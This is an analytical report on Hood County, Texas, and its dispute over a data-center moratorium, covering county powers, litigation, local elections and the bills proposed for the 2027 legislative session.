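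The county has effectively paused two projects by postponing its votes on them. Almost 16 weeks passed between the late March meeting and the dismissal, about as long as the four-month moratorium that Representative David Cook had proposed. Postponing a vote on a particular plan is easier to defend than refusing all applications, because the commissioners can point to missing information. If they kept postponing after a developer had supplied it, a court might well treat the delay as a denial.

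The county successfully argued that a concept plan was not one of the plans defined in the statute, but that argument could also hurt it. Sailfish and Amazon deny that the county can demand a concept plan, and they could now ask which statute authorizes the demand. The county would have to say that Subchapter K implies the power, much as supporters of a moratorium say that it implies a power to impose one.

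Pacifico's suit is closer to the moratorium question because it concerns the county's power to refuse a project. The county's authority under Subchapter K is clearest on water. If a court held that the county could not reject even one plan over water, that court would be unlikely to let the county stop all industrial applications. A win for the county would show that it can reject a project for a specific reason, but a moratorium would stop projects before the county had reviewed them.

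The approvals in May and June show how the threat of a lawsuit affected a commissioners court whose majority already doubted its powers, though they are not legal precedents. Robert Paterson, the land use professor, told Arauz Peña in June that after what happened in Hill County, no other county would try a moratorium, because "you basically just get clubbed with a ridiculous amount of money."

### County elections and the Granbury recall

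Massingill chose not to run again in 2026. The only candidate to replace him was Mark Lowery, a Republican who described himself as "a solid no" on data centers and had criticized Hughes at the 9 June meeting. Lowery is due to take office in January 2027.

His arrival could reverse the 3–2 majority against a moratorium, but only if Samuelson and Eagle keep their seats or are succeeded by people who share their position. They represent Precincts 2 and 4, whose commissioners Texas counties normally elect in the same years as the county judge. Coverage of the data center dispute does not mention either race. Andrews and Wilson, who hold the other two seats, are not up for election until 2028.

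Lowery has opposed data centers, but that does not commit him to voting for a moratorium. He would hear the same warnings about lawsuits that Massingill did, and Hill County's experience would support them. The development commission would probably give him a chance to vote on a moratorium. It was still pressing for one in late May, although it could not get the proposal onto the commissioners' agenda.

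The dispute has also weakened some residents' party loyalty in a county where more than 80% of voters usually vote Republican for president. "Red or blue, if you vote against data centers, we'll vote for you," Cheryl Shadden, a longtime Republican who led the campaign to turn Mitchell Bend into a city, told Fort Worth Weekly.

In Granbury, residents tried to remove city officials over Project Patriot, the data center site the city had annexed. On 7 April, when the council rezoned the land for industry, Mayor Jim Jarratt and City Manager Chris Coffman denied knowing of Bilateral Energy's plans before the annexation. Samuelson later challenged their account, citing a document that described a Bilateral Energy "data center campus and power generation development," according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Coffman declined to comment because of a pending lawsuit.

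Residents began recall efforts against five city leaders in mid-July and collected about 800 signatures. Sentendrey and Freemon reported that the city was ready to schedule an election when a lawyer for an undisclosed client sued, and that the election was on hold by 6 October. The recall applies only to city officials, so it could not remove any of the five county officials who voted on the moratorium.

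## Proposals to settle county powers by new state law

The Texas Legislature, which wrote Subchapter K, can settle the dispute over Hood County's powers. It could add a section that lets the county suspend applications, give every county that power, or declare that no county has it. A clear statute would override any attorney general opinion, and courts would have to apply it unless it violated the state or federal constitution.

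The next regular session begins on 12 January 2027 and can last until 31 May. New laws normally take effect about 90 days after a session ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber's members vote for an earlier date. Counties might therefore have to wait until late summer to use a new power, and developers who expected it could file their plans first. The special session that Hood County requested in February would have shortened the wait.

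The November 2026 elections probably improved the chances of a law restricting data centers. Democrats won a majority of state leadership positions, according to Walden's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Greg Abbott, had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passed "real protections" for Texans, according to Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). She is unlikely to sign a bill that only forbids county moratoriums, and lawmakers would need two-thirds of each chamber to override her veto. But her promise of a state moratorium does not commit her to letting counties order their own.

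### Whether the February pause would qualify under a moratorium law

In June 2026, Hunt County, northeast of Dallas, endorsed a draft state law on county moratoriums, the proposed Chapter 237. Such a law has to specify what can trigger a pause, what evidence the county needs, how long the pause can last, which projects are exempt and how a developer can challenge it in court. Those terms would determine whether a pause like the one Hood County considered was lawful.

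| Issue | Hood County's draft order | Kind of law the order would satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The county's rules did not define or address industrial development | One that accepts outdated rules as a reason, but not one that requires an existing shortage of water or road capacity |
| Evidence | Ten possible findings for the commissioners to check, with no study attached | One that accepts the commissioners' own findings after a hearing |
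| Projects covered | Large industrial development of any kind | One that covers all large industry, but not one limited to data centers |
| Length | Up to six months, with no procedure for an extension | One with a limit of six months or more |
| Exemptions | Complete applications already delivered, and waivers on narrow grounds | Most versions |
| Court review | None in the order, which sent requests for waivers to the commissioners | One that gives developers a right to sue in the statute itself |

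The order was weakest on evidence. The Hood County Commissioners Court wrote in the draft that the county "requires additional study to understand the potential impacts" of industrial development. Under the order, the Development Commission had to base the permanent rules on "established data and verifiable scientific information," but the pause itself did not have to meet that standard. The February pause would almost certainly have failed under a law that required proof of harm before the vote.

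Requiring proof of harm would also make such a law of little use to counties. A county wants a pause mainly when it does not yet know how much harm a project will do, and once it has proof, it can usually write rules right away. But if the law required no evidence, a county could stop any unpopular project by announcing a study. A reasonable compromise would require evidence that developers are proposing projects the existing rules do not cover. Hood County could have met that test in February, when it had at least four data center proposals and no rules aimed at industry.

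If the legislature had extended House Bill 2559's rules for cities to counties, the order would have had a different problem, because a 3–2 vote in favor would not have been enough to adopt a moratorium.

A state law that clearly gave counties the power to impose a pause might have changed the vote. Kevin Andrews and Ron Massingill opposed the pause largely because they thought the county lacked that power, and Massingill wanted the legislature to grant it. The pause would have passed if either had supported it. They also worried about the cost of litigation. A state law would not have fully resolved that concern, because a developer could still claim a taking under the U.S. Constitution, as RCM Hill did in its suit against Hill County.

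### Calls for a statewide halt

Other proposals would have the state impose the pause. Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller called for a temporary statewide halt. State Representative Helen Kerwin wanted a special session and an immediate statewide pause, according to New Project Media's *Texas lawmakers exploring data center legislation options amidst rising opposition*. In July, Gina Hinojosa's campaign urged Abbott to order a moratorium himself until the legislature met (*Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026).

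On 3 August Abbott told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to approve no more data centers until they had audited every one seeking a grid connection. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) describes the directive, which applied to projects already in ERCOT's connection process.

Public Citizen, which had supported Hood County's pause, thought this was far too little. In testimony to the House Committee on State Affairs on 19 August, Shelley (2026), in *Data Centers*, argued that Texas had no real moratorium. ERCOT's pause did not reach other grids, projects smaller than 75 megawatts, or gas plants built beside data centers to supply them directly. It might even encourage developers to build more of those plants. The group wanted the state to suspend:

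- all construction of data centers
- land purchases and zoning changes for them
- environmental permits for data centers and the power plants beside them
- state and local tax breaks
- new connections to any grid that serves Texas

The gap for gas plants was particularly relevant to Hood County. Rita Beving, the Public Citizen consultant, told New Project Media that all but one of the data centers planned there would be built alongside natural gas projects. Abbott closed part of the gap in September when he extended the state's pause to environmental permits. Public Citizen's version is much broader than anything Hood County considered. It would stop private land sales and construction already under way, so it would lead to stronger claims for compensation.

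A statewide halt would protect the county's residents for a time, but when it ended, the commissioners would have the same disputed powers as before unless the legislature had changed them.

### The powers counties have asked for

Public Citizen also asked the legislature to give counties permanent authority over data centers. Shelley listed five subjects:

1. the distance between a data center and homes, schools, places of worship, day-care centers and medical facilities
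2. the use of drinking water, storm water and wastewater
3. polluting diesel engines used for backup power
4. noise at the edge of the site, including sound too low for people to hear
5. a bond or other guarantee to pay for removing the facility, restoring the land or repairing roads

Hood County would gain more from the listed powers over distance and noise than from the one over water, because Subchapter K already covers water and wastewater facilities but not noise or the location of private buildings. A county with these powers would have less need for a moratorium. It might still want a short one while it wrote its first rules, but the list does not include the power to impose one.

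According to the testimony, 31 of Texas's 254 counties, or about one in eight, had passed resolutions asking the legislature for more authority. Its list, however, has 32 names, including Hood, Hunt, Hill and Somervell. Their requests differed. Angelina County asked for local powers over buffer zones, noise and light, while Anderson County wanted uniform statewide standards.

Commissioners in Austin County, west of Houston, went beyond a request and voted unanimously on 27 July for a moratorium on data centers and battery storage, less than eight weeks after Hill County had withdrawn its own. Robert Paterson, the land use professor, had predicted that no other county would try. MultiState, a government relations firm, reports that the Hill County lawsuit did lead other Texas counties to abandon similar plans.

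Public Citizen's best argument for new county powers comes from the agreements counties make without them. The group searched about 4,100 local development agreements in a state database and found 33 for data centers, 13 of them with counties. These mostly covered employment, infrastructure spending and payments in place of taxes, and seldom dealt with water, noise or light, which neighbors complained about most. Somervell County's noise limit for Amazon was therefore unusual, and the county gave up most of its property taxes on the project to get it.

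The testimony also estimated what such deals cost. In its example, a data center gains $40 million in value each year until it reaches $200 million in the fifth year. A full ten-year exemption from a 2% tax would save the company about $32 million, or $1.6 million for each of 20 jobs. This overstates the loss if the company would have gone elsewhere without the tax break. It also uses the minimum number of jobs for a state tax exemption, while one Hood County plan listed 220. Still, the estimate shows how expensive it can be for a county to buy protections that a city could require.

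### Bills for the 2027 session

Texas lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on 9 November, the first day of filing (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). They can keep filing until mid-March.

The most important data center bill so far is Senate Bill 338 by Charles Perry, a Lubbock Republican who chairs the Senate committee on water and rural affairs. It has 15 joint authors, including Senator-elect David Cook, who had urged Hood County to adopt a moratorium in February. With Perry, they make up 16 of the Senate's 31 members. Perry's press release, which appears in The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources* (2026), describes several requirements:

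- Future data centers would have to use closed-loop cooling, something equally efficient, or an alternative source such as brackish water.
- Developers would disclose how much water they expected to need, and operators would report what they used each year.
- The Public Utility Commission could set statewide standards for noise, light and buffer zones.
- Local tax abatements could cover no more than 50% of a facility's market value.

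A company would have to comply with the rules to receive certain state approvals, a grid connection or a local tax abatement. That would make them much harder to ignore than Hood County's rules, which carry only small fines.

The cooling rule could greatly reduce water use. The commission told a Senate hearing in September that traditional evaporative systems use about 3.8 times as much water for cooling as closed-loop systems. The reporting rule would address the lack of reliable water estimates that had troubled the Hood County commissioners. Only 155 of the 377 data centers that the state surveyed about their water use replied on time.

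As Perry describes it, however, the bill would have a state agency set the standards instead of counties. Hood County's residents might still get the noise limits they wanted. If the cap on abatements also applied to agreements like Somervell County's, counties would lose some of their current leverage.

Abbott's recommendations in June took a similar approach. They included setbacks and noise measures (Warner, Thornton and Belcher, 2026, *Texas Gov. Greg Abbott Calls for Sweeping Legislative Action on Data Centers*) but no expansion of local control (Martinez, 2026, *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*). In July, The Texas Tribune reported, he went further and called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods, while many rural counties were asking for the power to make that decision themselves.

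By early December, no bill on county moratoriums by Shelby Slawson, Paul Bettencourt or Jared Patterson had appeared in coverage of the dispute. Slawson seems the most likely to propose one for Hood County, since she wrote the day after the February vote that local officials "need our help in the upcoming 90th session," according to Texas Policy Research. Bettencourt and Patterson had instead suggested legislation to help private parties harmed by a county that exceeded its powers.

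### The case against new county powers

Texas Policy Research, which favors limited government, argues that lawmakers should clarify existing law before they create new powers. It wants them to explain how Subchapter K and the rest of Chapter 231 fit with the subdivision deadlines in Chapter 232 and with vested rights. That would be useful whichever side prevailed, since Hood County and its developers have already gone to court over those deadlines. But to clarify Subchapter K on moratoriums, lawmakers would have to decide whether to allow them.

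The group's broader objection is that different local rules would make Texas less predictable for companies that invest billions of dollars. Local rules already vary somewhat. Austin County has a moratorium, and El Paso requires a 300-foot buffer between data centers and residential areas, according to MultiState. Other industries have long worked with zoning that varies from city to city, so variation alone is a weak reason to deny counties any say. It is a better argument for statewide standards like Perry's, which would give companies one set of rules while still protecting neighbors.

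Stronger local powers do not end the argument. The city of San Marcos banned data centers by making them ineligible under its zoning laws, and Bettencourt promised to challenge the ban, as Hallas (2026) reported in *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*. Most counties have no zoning power to use in this way.

Developers and their supporters also appeal to property rights. A rancher near Tolar who wants to sell land for a data center loses money if the county's pause drives the buyer away, and RCM Hill's contracts in Hill County show how much money can be at stake. But Perry, a Republican, used the same principle to defend restrictions, saying the rights of existing homeowners "deserve consideration alongside the interests of new development."

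Tax revenue is another reason to avoid delay. *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026) covers a study projecting that data centers will generate that amount annually by 2028, though it also found that they would keep billions more through tax breaks. A six-month pause would postpone a county's share of this revenue, or eliminate it if the developer left, which is a real possibility when a project has a deadline for connecting to the grid.

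Texas Policy Research also argues that nuisance and trespass law may already protect neighbors. A landowner can sue for nuisance when someone else's use of land substantially interferes with the landowner's use of their own. This approach has an advantage over a moratorium because it targets actual harm, so a quiet data center that used little water could go ahead.

The main reply is that nuisance suits usually come only after the harm. A court can sometimes block a nuisance in advance, but the neighbors must show that it is likely, which is difficult when a concept plan omits the power source and cooling system. After construction, a judge may be reluctant to shut down a facility worth billions and may award money instead. The neighbors of Hood County's bitcoin mine would also have to pay to prove their case.

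Nuisance law helps even less with groundwater. Texas generally follows the rule of capture, which lets landowners pump the water beneath their land even if a neighbor's well runs dry, except in cases of waste or malice. A resident who relies on wells, as Dianna Wright does, could therefore lose her water and have no good claim against the data center that pumped it.

Groundwater districts can limit pumping before that happens. Beving told New Project Media that the local district was pausing permits for more than 50 million gallons while it developed new requirements. If that threshold is annual, the pause would apply to Comanche Circle's original request of 150,000 gallons a day, or about 55 million a year, but not to the lower figure its developer gave in June. The pause weakens the case for a county moratorium based on water alone, but it does not address noise or smoke. To limit those,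 Hood County's residents would still need new state standards, new county powers or a successful lawsuit.
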